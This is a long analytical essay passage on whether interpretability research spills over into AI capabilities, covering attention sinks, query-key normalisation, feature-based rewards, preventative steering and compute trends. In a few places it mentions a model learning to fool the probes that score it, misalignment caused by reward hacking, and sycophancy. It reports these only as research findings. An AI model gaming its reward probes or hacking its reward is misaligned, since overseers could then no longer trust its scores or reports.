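In the same paper, Xiao and colleagues trained small models with alternatives to the accidental sink. One was a learnable extra token at the start of every text. Another was a formula Evan Miller had proposed earlier in 2023, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. If three tokens each score −3, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 33%. With the extra 1, each gets about 4%, for a total of 13%. The learnable token worked better in their tests.

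OpenAI used a version of Miller's formula in gpt-oss, citing both his proposal and the work on attention sinks. Each head learns its own number to add to the denominator, so it can give almost no weight to any token. Half the layers in these models attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which would otherwise cause trouble once the first token falls outside that window.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the best evidence of what the learned sink contributes. Xiaomi adopted OpenAI's design and compared three versions of a 32-billion-weight model on tests of knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH) and mathematics (MATH).

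| Version | MMLU | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 9.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 8.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 10.3 |

Xiaomi's final model uses windows in 39 of its 48 layers. The company reports that they cut cache size and attention computation nearly sixfold on long texts. Without the sink, the windows would have made the model worse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar learned term and cites both Xiao and colleagues and OpenAI, so the route from a finding about trained models to large commercial ones is unusually well documented.

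*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of the same design in a pilot model with about 10 billion weights. The learned sink absorbed attention in some heads but didn't fully replace the first token, and the developers left it out because it brought no consistent improvement.

### Gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team found a different remedy by a method much closer to empirical search. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants of attention with gates in different places. The best one multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computed from the current token. The attention weights still add up to 1, but a head whose gates are near 0 contributes almost nothing.

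In a model with 15 billion weights, this gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8, while adding less than 2% to the running time. A simpler gate with only 1.6 million extra weights did almost as well. Adding 201 million weights as extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95.

When Qiu and colleagues studied why the gate worked, they found that the share of attention going to the first token had fallen from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activations had shrunk by a factor of about 11. Training was also steadier with the gate. When they trained a smaller 48-layer model on a trillion tokens at a learning rate of 0.008, the ordinary version diverged but the gated version trained normally. After they extended a model's context to 128,000 tokens, the gated version scored 58.8 on a test of long texts and the ordinary version scored 31.7. The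 scores had been nearly equal at the earlier limit of 32,000 tokens, so sinks may do little harm within the length a model has trained on.

Qwen3.5 uses the gate. *TokenGate* (2026) describes it in every full-attention layer of the 2-billion-weight version, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces it to the paper by Qiu and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues credit Bondarenko and colleagues, who used gates in 2023 to remove outliers from smaller transformers and make them easier to quantise. The work on sinks therefore overlapped with the work on 8-bit inference.

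Fuller explanations came during or after adoption. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports the softmax explanation by showing that models with up to a billion parameters formed no sinks when their attention weights didn't have to add up to 1. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how a few early layers produce huge activations, which normalisation turns into nearly identical keys that attract attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies three components behind the sink in that model and shows that disrupting any of them can weaken, remove or move the sink.

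Researchers still disagree about how far to suppress sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing them completely made models worse, while reducing them moderately helped. Qiu and colleagues nearly eliminated sinks and saw improvements, so the best level of suppression may depend on the method.

### Attention scores that grow during training

In 2023, Google researchers trained a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters and found that its attention scores kept growing until each head put nearly all its weight on one token, at which point training failed. A score is the product of a query and a key, so tripling the length of both makes the score nine times as large. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give two tokens weights of 73% and 27%, while scores of 18 and 9 give 99.99% and 0.01% and shrink the gradient that could correct the scores by a factor of about 1,600.

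*QUEST* (2026) describes how this growth can reinforce itself. When a token helps lower the loss, training can lengthen its key, which attracts more attention from other tokens. Tokens with shorter keys then get less attention and have less influence on later updates.

The Google team's remedy was query-key normalisation, which rescales each query and key before multiplying them. In the version in *IMU-1* (2026), each vector q becomes

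q / √(average of the squares of its entries)

A vector of 64 numbers then always has length 8. The product of a query and a key can't exceed 64, or 8 after the usual division by √64, though the model can still learn a multiplier that enlarges it. *IMU-1* credits the method to 2020 work by Henry and colleagues, before the 22-billion-weight model failed. The diagnosis therefore gave developers a strong reason to use an existing method.

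Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced the failure with little compute by training small transformers at high learning rates. The queries and keys were getting longer, not better aligned. Without normalisation, larger models failed at lower learning rates, but a normalised model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, far above normal. They also extrapolated the growth of the attention scores to predict that a larger model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, then trained it and confirmed the prediction.

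Developers now use the method widely. *DeepSeek-V4* normalises queries and keys to prevent exploding scores. During the training of *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model for tables of data, the attention scales grew and the loss jumped, so its developers added normalisation. After that, some of the learned scales kept growing, but the loss stayed nearly constant.

How well normalisation works depends on the rest of the design. The public model OLMo-3 normalises all heads in a layer together. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that scores still grew under that scheme with Muon, a newer optimiser, because a few heads could become very large while the layer's total stayed under control. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth. In *Controlling changes to attention logits*, Anson and Aitchison (2025) point out that normalisation also conflicts with designs that save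 memory by never storing full keys, and they adjust the learning rates of the query and key weights instead. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes a way to combine normalisation with such a design.

### Removing tokens, heads and layers

A developer can skip parts of a model that contribute little. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* lists this among the possible uses of interpretability, along with choosing better training data, finding what a smaller model has failed to learn from a larger one, and retraining only the components relevant to a task. Most of the list describes what interpretability could do, and this part of the review doesn't mention outlier features, attention sinks or query-key normalisation.

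One of the studies it cites comes closer to reading a network's learned mechanisms. Voita and colleagues (2019) examined the heads of a translation model and found that some had recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in the part that reads the source sentence lowered the model's standard translation score by only 0.15 points. The heads with clear functions tended to remain longest, but a training procedure chose which ones to remove.

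To decide which layers to cut from a model, Gromov and colleagues (2024) compared the activations before and after each stretch of layers. They removed the stretch that changed the activations least, then briefly retrained the model. In some models they could remove up to half the layers before scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. Their method requires measuring how similar activations are, but not knowing what the layers do.

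Other methods shorten the cache. H2O, from 2023, keeps the most recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. *TokenGate* trains a small component in an early layer to choose which tokens the later layers need.

NVIDIA used activation measurements to prune layers and neurons when it made its smaller Minitron models in 2024. But large developers have mostly built models that need less memory from the start, as Xiaomi did with attention windows. The evidence that developers have adopted pruning is therefore weaker than the evidence for quantisation or learned sinks.

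### Interpretability or engineering diagnosis?

If interpretability means explaining a trained network's behaviour by examining its weights and activations, the work on attention sinks clearly qualifies. Xiao and colleagues inspected trained models, found a learned behaviour, tested a rival explanation and based a fix on what they found. LLM.int8() also qualifies, though its explanation was shallower, because Dettmers and colleagues found where the outliers were and that the model needed them, but not exactly what they did.

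Query-key normalisation is better described as engineering diagnosis. Researchers noticed a quantity growing until training failed, and limited it. They didn't need to know what any head had learned, so the case resembles batch normalisation. Researchers found gated attention through a search and explained it afterwards, and most pruning methods rank components by a simple score.

The strength of the bitter-lesson reply depends on what counts as interpretability. On the broad definition, interpretability has already sped up capabilities by making widely used models cheaper to run. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that the study of learned features contributed almost nothing to algorithmic progress, because that estimate covered training efficiency, not inference. If interpretability means reverse-engineering a model's mechanisms in detail, usually for safety, these cases provide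 almost no evidence of spillover, because the detailed studies of how attention sinks form mostly arrived after developers had a remedy.

The narrow definition is less reassuring than it seems for a safety team deciding whether to publish. The team might prefer it because the researchers behind these savings were trying to make models cheaper or better. But anyone plotting attention patterns for safety reasons could also have noticed the sinks, and developers could have used the finding in the same way. Safety research may have avoided causing this spillover only because someone else published first.

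Studying trained models still probably made only a modest difference. Miller had proposed his formula before StreamingLLM appeared, and the Qwen team found its gate by comparing variants. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* also describes a component that learns which blocks of text to read, and that consistently selected the block containing the first token although nobody had programmed it to. Training thus produced what StreamingLLM's designers had put in by hand, much as Sutton would expect. Studying trained models probably brought the remedies forward by months or a few years, which is long enough to affect several generations of models.

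### Turning a saving into a more capable model

Most of these findings produced cost-reducing spillover. LLM.int8(), for example, is designed only to match the original model's performance at lower cost. But a saving can also advance the frontier if a developer with a fixed budget spends it on a better model.

Cheaper inference can directly help reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Xiaomi describes generating the attempts as the main bottleneck in this kind of training.

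Suppose a training budget is 100 units, of which generating attempts takes 60 and everything else, mainly updating the weights, takes 40. If inference cost halves, the same run costs 30 + 40 = 70 units. The developer can spend the remaining 30 on a run that is 100/70, or about 1.43, times as large. Alternatively, it can keep the number and cost of updates the same and generate twice as many attempts to choose from. If generation takes a share s of the budget and its cost falls to a fraction c of what it was, the whole run can grow by a factor of

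1 / (1 − s + s × c)

Even if generation became free, this factor would be only 1/0.4, or 2.5, because the updates would still cost 40 units.

Capability would usually increase by less than the number of samples. If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added 10 points to a test score, a 1.43-fold increase would add about 1.5 points. If a frontier developer's reinforcement learning budget were growing fourfold a year, halving the cost of inference would let it reach a given scale of training about three months sooner.

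Halving the memory a model needs doesn't necessarily halve the cost of inference, as BLOOM's unchanged speed shows. Quantisation can also make the model that generates the attempts behave slightly differently from the model being trained, which can make reinforcement learning less stable. The real benefit could therefore be smaller than in the example.

Efficiency gains lead more clearly to new capabilities when they allow longer contexts. If only 9 of 48 equally large layers have to store the whole text, the same cache memory can hold a text about five times as long. For someone with a fixed amount of memory, reducing the memory each text needs is largely the same as making it possible to process texts that didn't fit before.

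Developers can also use the saved memory to run a larger model. The larger gpt-oss model would take up about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but OpenAI's quantised version takes up about 65. Hardware that could only just hold the 16-bit model could therefore hold a quantised model with about 3.6 times as many weights. That model would still cost more to train, which limits how much capability a developer can gain from the saved memory.

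Steadier training also affects the frontier, because a failed run produces no useful model. Wortsman and colleagues found that the problem query-key normalisation addresses became harder to avoid as they enlarged their models, so it might have obstructed the biggest training runs. But developers could also have used lower learning rates or other limits on attention scores. The method's contribution to the frontier is therefore its advantage over the best substitute, which may be much smaller than the difference between a successful run and a failed one.

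### Wider access without a higher ceiling

One could argue that these savings mainly let more people use existing capabilities. Dettmers and colleagues presented LLM.int8() as a way to make large models more accessible by running them on a single server with consumer graphics cards. The companies that trained those models already had enough hardware to run them. Halving the memory requirement can let a university group use a model it otherwise couldn't run, but it may only reduce a large company's costs.

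The gpt-oss models also fit this view. The larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, but by OpenAI's account its accuracy only approached that of o4-mini, a model the company had already released. From its tests, OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because existing open models came close on most tests. Mertens and colleagues found that technique matters more below the frontier than at it, which is also consistent with this view.

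Companies can also use the savings to lower prices or serve more customers. If every company adopts a published method, competition may push them to pass much of the savings on to users rather than spend it on training. The best model would then be no more capable, but many more people could afford a model close to it.

The weakness of this view is that the same processors can often serve customers, generate training data and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, which leaves a large budget for generating data and running experiments. A model that is cheaper to run lets researchers do more of both, even if customers get most of the savings. Wider access can also increase the number of people who find improvements.

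The access view is strongest for methods that compress a finished model, because the developer has already paid for training and the compressed model is at best about as good as the original. It is weaker for changes that developers make before training, such as learned sinks and gates, since these can affect how much reinforcement learning or context they can afford. Xiaomi reported that its model rivalled leading public models with two or three times as many weights, a gain in efficiency, and that it beat all of them at software engineering, which would be an advance among public models. But Xiaomi also changed its data and its later training, so it is unclear from the result how much the more efficient attention contributed.

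## Using a model's internals to guide its training, 2025 and 2026

The work on quantisation and learned sinks began with finished models. In 2025 and 2026, several groups began using a model's activations during training to influence what it learns. This approach could contradict the reply's third premise, which separates understanding from search and scalable methods. But it is a serious challenge only if the gains persist in larger models, exceed what simpler methods achieve with the same compute, and include general capability as well as better behaviour.

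### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire calls its version of this approach intentional design. In the 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath of Goodfire describes ordinary training as guess and check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, change the data or settings, and train again. He wants developers to see what each example would teach the model and choose which parts it learns.

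His example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts teaches the model both habits. Goodfire separates them by using a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features that people can label. For each feature, a program measures how far the gradient points along the feature's direction, multiplies the result by the feature's activation, and averages over the text to give a score. High-scoring features include those for pirate speech, encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". A developer could then train the model to learn the maths without these other habits.

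Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the data still reward pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath therefore wants methods that don't work against gradient descent, a principle he calls "not fighting backprop" (short for backpropagation).

McGrath believes the approach puts Goodfire "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson". The company would spend more computation on backpropagation, for example by having a language model check every update against a written constitution. He denies that it wants to write networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. Eric Ho, also of Goodfire, similarly argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* for methods that scale with compute "rather than imposing our preconceptions".

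The denial is mostly fair, because Sutton warned against writing in the solution. A developer who wants maths without pirate speech is stating a goal, and gradient descent still has to work out how to do the maths. But a method can avoid that mistake and still scale badly. McGrath expects a "dramatically better return to scale" but has not measured one, and he says that current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours. He also concedes that developers could fix the pirate example in other ways, such as training on pairs of pirate and ordinary solutions.

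If intentional design succeeded, some of the resulting capability gains would be deliberate. McGrath expects models to learn from fewer examples, because an expert's written comment contains far more information than a single score. He says Goodfire is not trying to build superintelligence through self-improving AI, but other companies could use published methods for that purpose.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in these claims. It is building its methods into Silico, a platform it offers to people who train models. According to the podcast Latent Space, the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

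### Features as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can check a sum cheaply, but checking the facts in a long answer usually takes a large model with web search. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with readings of a model's own activations. They worked at Goodfire and trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights, to make fewer false claims:

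1. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as biology and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the factual claims and used web search to label each one as supported or not.
2. The researchers trained probes, small networks that read Gemma's activations, to find claims and predict Gemini's labels.
3. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it.
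4. Further probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimated whether the retraction or correction was good. The reward was this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma provided.
5. The researchers used these rewards for reinforcement learning.

A model trained this way might learn to fool the probes without becoming more accurate. To make that harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. After training, the probes chose between corrections about as well when reading the trained model's activations as when reading the frozen copy's.

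The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of the reduction depended on keeping the probes in use. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and picked the best. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims, so roughly half the benefit didn't require reinforcement learning.

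General ability hardly changed across ten standard benchmarks, where the largest difference was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. More accurate long answers are valuable, but these results show that the training corrected a behaviour without improving general capability.

Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search, or 90 times as much. Prasad and colleagues did not run the expensive version, so nobody knows how much better its results would have been. They compared the probes with having Gemma grade its own corrections in words. With 256 corrections to choose from, the probes did nearly 15 points better, which is good evidence that the activations contained information that could not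 be obtained by asking Gemma.

A small text model trained on Gemini's grades would be a closer rival, and it would need no access to activations. Gemini also graded the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect errors particular to Gemini, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

### Steering along a trait during fine-tuning

Researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), finding one requires only a written description of the trait. Researchers collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. For example, if two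 activations average 5 and 2 in sycophantic responses and 1 and 2 in the others, the vector is (4, 0).

Subtracting the vector while a finished model is running suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training data would push the model's activations 4 units towards flattery. If the vector has already moved them 4 units, the model fits the data without changing its weights in that direction. When developers remove the vector, the model should be no more flattering than it was before fine-tuning, but it keeps whatever else it learned.

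Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7 billion weights. They taught it 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. Learning unfamiliar facts also made the model hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. Preventative steering strong enough to return hallucination to its original level reduced that accuracy to 79%, while steering the finished model to the same level reduced it to 37%. MMLU scores held up only with preventative steering. Preventative steering therefore preserved much more of what the model had learned than steering after training did, but it added no ability.

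Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried the method on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, but the vectors seem to control more than the traits they are named after. In the largest model, which they had fine-tuned on data that encourages hallucination, steering cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 91.2% to 6.3%, while hallucination fell only to 70%. The fine-tuning data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have undone much of that damage. With the sycophancy vector, the safety changes were smaller, and in every model at least two benchmarks moved in opposite directions. Each result comes from a single run.

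Developers can get a similar effect with inoculation prompting, in which they instruct the model to show the unwanted trait during training and remove the instruction afterwards. The instruction accounts for the trait in the data, so training is less likely to make the trait permanent. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering in nine tasks, using models with up to 70 billion weights. On average, the two methods struck different balances between suppressing an unwanted trait and keeping a wanted one, and neither was clearly better.

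Steering had an advantage where prompts couldn't produce the trait. In one task, the researchers trained a model on French text written in a cipher to teach it the French but not the cipher. The model couldn't write in the cipher on request, so an instruction to do so didn't stop it from learning the cipher. Prompting was among the weakest methods across three tasks of this kind, while preventative steering did well in two of them. In models trained with prompting, prompts that resembled the original instruction, or even negated it, could also bring the trait back.

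However, Riché and colleagues found that their own method did better than either on average, though with wide uncertainty. They trained a small set of extra weights to show the unwanted trait, attached it during the main fine-tuning, and then discarded it. This doesn't require finding a direction in the activations or understanding the extra weights. Concept ablation, which removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training, did worse than both prompting and preventative steering. In these comparisons, ordinary training did at least as well as the methods that relied on an interpretable direction.

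### Choosing data by its effect on activations

Developers can also use a model's activations to decide what to train it on. The simplest method takes the activations that a training example produces, multiplies each one by the matching number in a trait vector, and adds the results. A high total suggests that the example expresses the trait.

In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures of half ordinary data and half harmful or faulty data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the model's tendency to behave badly in other situations. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how each example affects a model's output, took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples. A vector method took 57 seconds, and vector methods worked about as well in many settings.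 A method that combined vectors with gradients worked best but was no faster than influence functions.

Goodfire applied a related idea to preference data, which consist of pairs of responses with one marked as better. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, run both responses through a model and use statistical tests to find features that distinguish the preferred ones. A developer can then decide which of those features the model shouldn't learn. One remedy is to subtract them from the reward:

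r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. In theory, this kind of training multiplies the probability of a response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where β limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, one gets 1 more unit of reward than the other, and β is 0.5. Training makes the higher-reward answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If 0.6 of the extra reward came from flattery, removing that 0.6 reduces the ratio to e^0.8, or about 2.2.

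Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports tests on models with 8 billion to 70 billion weights. Its main dataset was Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 had published and used for its Olmo models. Predictions made before training explained 90% of the variation in what models learned. Training on Dolci improved general performance but made models more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to examples whose preferred responses complied with such requests, as Ai2 (2026) also describes. The analysis also found a cluster of stories in which characters' flatulence kills fish, which nobody would have thought to test for.

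Goodfire says training on the repaired data improved general performance by a similar amount without the loss of safety. Its remedies only partly reduced two other faults, invented web links and flattery in response to nonsensical physics. In these cases, understanding preserved a capability gain that was already available from the data. Understanding could still speed up development, because a developer who finds a fault before training may avoid a failed run. That would also count against the third premise.

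Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, tried to raise general performance more directly. They used features from Gemma 3 12B to select 100 examples from a large training set. For each feature, they computed

importance = average activation × strength of effect ÷ unpredictability

A feature's strength of effect is the length of its direction in the sparse autoencoder, and its unpredictability is the entropy of its activations when it is active. The method ranks examples by how strongly they express the most important features, with one random feature added for variety. Two rival methods need no interpretability. GRAPE selects examples that resemble what the model would already write, and S2L uses a smaller model's losses during training.

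The table gives their results for Qwen 3 8B. The first score is the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to a reference model's, and the second is an average over standard benchmarks.

| Training data | Preferred answers | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 12.16 | 42.58 |
| 100 random examples | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| 100 chosen by GRAPE | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 chosen by S2L | 14.77 | 41.07 |
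| 100 chosen by features | 13.66 | 41.17 |

The feature method beat random selection by only 0.37 points on the benchmarks, and beat the two other methods by less. With Llama 3.1 8B and a different dataset, it scored 23.70, below both random selection at 24.13 and the full dataset at 26.85. It also required extra computation, because finding its fivefold sample of features took a full pass through the data with a 12-billion-weight model.

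*H-MSAE* (2026), another study of data selection, notes that an even cruder rule, choosing long responses, can be a strong baseline. Swift and Psounis fixed the length of every example, so their small gains on Qwen can't come from length alone.

### Nanda's reassessment and simple baselines

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had become less ambitious for the field by July 2025, when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him. He had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Wiblin summarised Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision, reverse-engineering models so thoroughly that people could rely on the results, is "probably dead".

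Nanda's team found that linear probes, a simple tool that takes a weighted sum of activations, detected harmful prompts better than sparse autoencoders did. The autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models had taken 20 petabytes of storage and about as much compute as training GPT-3. Nanda still considered sparse autoencoders useful, and pointed to a contest at Anthropic in which teams that used them found a model's hidden objective.

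Nanda's judgement counts against McGrath's long-term hope of specifying arbitrarily complex behaviour, which would require a much more detailed understanding of models than anyone has. It matters less for feature rewards, because a probe can provide a useful score without explaining how the model works. Nanda's evidence suggests that the crudest readings of activations may be the most practical for training.

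Prompts are a harder baseline to beat. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured how often a model followed a supplied text on 137 questions. The model did so 56.9% of the time with its activations steered, 55.5% with a prompt, and 75.9% after training on preference pairs. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1.

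Those experiments steered models that were already trained, so they are indirect evidence about steering during training. But they suggest that a vector can strengthen an existing tendency much more easily than it can supply missing knowledge. If so, methods based on such vectors would be better at correcting behaviour than at teaching new abilities.

### Evidence from larger models

The models in these studies had between 7 and 70 billion weights, and the results don't establish how the benefits change with scale. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, preventative steering reduced sycophancy to 59.8% in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and 76.4% in the 14-billion-weight one, while hallucination fell to 77.3% in the smaller model and 70.0% in the larger. Neither difference is reliable, because the researchers had not searched for the best layer to steer in the larger model.

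*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, reports a small test in which larger models had a narrower range of usable steering strengths. That test also used models that had already been trained. McGrath reports that using feature rewards held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, which is evidence about longer training but not about larger models.

None of these results is a frontier developer's report that using internals in training made its models more capable in general. The closest is a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers, cited by Riché and colleagues, that inoculation prompting cut misalignment caused by reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning. But that method uses a prompt rather than the model's internals, and it corrected a behaviour rather than adding general capability. The lack of a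 reported capability gain is weak evidence that none occurred, because the methods are new and a company could profit by keeping such a gain secret.

If a general gain does appear, it will most likely come from feature rewards. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer, and developers would like to extend it to tasks where checking is expensive. A probe that made grading 90 times cheaper could let them train on many more of those tasks. The gain would last only as long as the probe's scores kept tracking real quality while the model trained against them.

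## Whether slower growth in compute and data would make understanding more valuable

A probe that makes grading 90 times cheaper matters less to a company that can buy more computation. Sutton's argument also depends on how fast computation grows, since he accepted that if computation were constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. Slower growth would therefore weaken the bitter-lesson reply, but it is unclear by how much, because computation would still be growing and Sutton was writing about knowledge of a task, not knowledge of how a model works.

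### Spending, chips and text in 2026

Spending on data centres is still rising fast. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) reports more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January.

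Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter, below the $50 billion it had forecast, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期* ("Microsoft's capital spending falls short of expectations"), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The company's chief financial officer said that outside suppliers had delivered some computing capacity late and that she expected higher memory and storage costs in 2027, which suggests tight supply rather than weaker demand.

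Financing could become a tighter limit on growth in compute. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that Google, Meta and Amazon had negative cash flow in the quarter, and that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value the day after reporting their results. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* ("Big tech, record profits but Wall Street trembles") cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash. Spending at that level would be roughly 60% more than the four companies plan to spend this year, so even this high forecast implies slower percentage growth than the past year's.

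Spending is only a rough guide to compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing performance each year. If spending kept growing by 84% a year, purchases of new computing capacity would grow about 2.4-fold a year (1.84 × 1.3). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if developers train models for longer or use a larger share of their hardware for each run. Developers can't keep doing this indefinitely, so growth in training compute will probably slow.

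Growth in compute may have slowed already, but the evidence is limited. Cunningham and colleagues find little public data on training compute since 2024. The best sign of a slowdown in the main training runs is Epoch AI's observation that capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training compute. But developers may have moved the computation elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

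Local opposition is another obstacle. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. The $85 billion is about 12% of what four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations have not yet affected the overall trend much. Power shortages could also slow construction, but Cunningham and colleagues present this as a future risk and have not measured it.

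Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public human-written text totaled roughly 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. Whether a shortage would slow progress depends on what can replace that text. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep producing data for later training, such as problems with checkable answers, possibly with help from AI systems. They found almost no estimates of what companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell whether data is becoming scarce.

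### How many months an efficiency gain saves

A method that reduces the compute needed for training is worth more when compute grows slowly. Suppose that the method gives a compute-equivalent gain of g, and that a developer's compute grows by a factor of r each year. Without the method, the developer would have to wait

ln g ÷ ln r

years for the same improvement. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a twofold gain saves about six months. If it grows only 1.5-fold a year, the same gain saves about 20 months. Other improvements in methods would shorten both waits.

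A longer wait for cheaper computation gives a company more reason to pay for research into efficiency. It also weakens Sutton's warning that improvements based on knowledge soon become obsolete, because gains from cheaper computation would take longer to overtake them. An interpretability finding that now gives a developer a lead of a few months could give it a lead of more than a year if competitors don't copy it.

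However, slow growth raises the value of every efficiency gain, including those from better chip software, cleaner data, and trial and error. A company short of compute would put its money into whichever of these saved the most per dollar. Interpretability would play a larger role only if it could compete with them. The best available evidence on that comes from China.

### DeepSeek's savings under export controls

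Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between processors. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the problem was bans on chip shipments and had never been money.

Sanderson and colleagues report that training DeepSeek's model took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta used about 11 times as many, 30.84 million, on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which also leave out its earlier research and test runs. If DeepSeek found its savings by trial and error, the comparison omits the compute used in that search.

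Most of the difference comes from one design choice. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Meta on about 15.6 trillion. By the usual approximation, the two runs took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

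The ratio is about 11.5, close to the ratio of chip-hours. Mixture of experts is much older than the export controls, and Meta chose a simpler design to keep training stable. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much DeepSeek gained by being short of chips. Sanderson and colleagues also describe an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion weights that matched Llama 2 7B using 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

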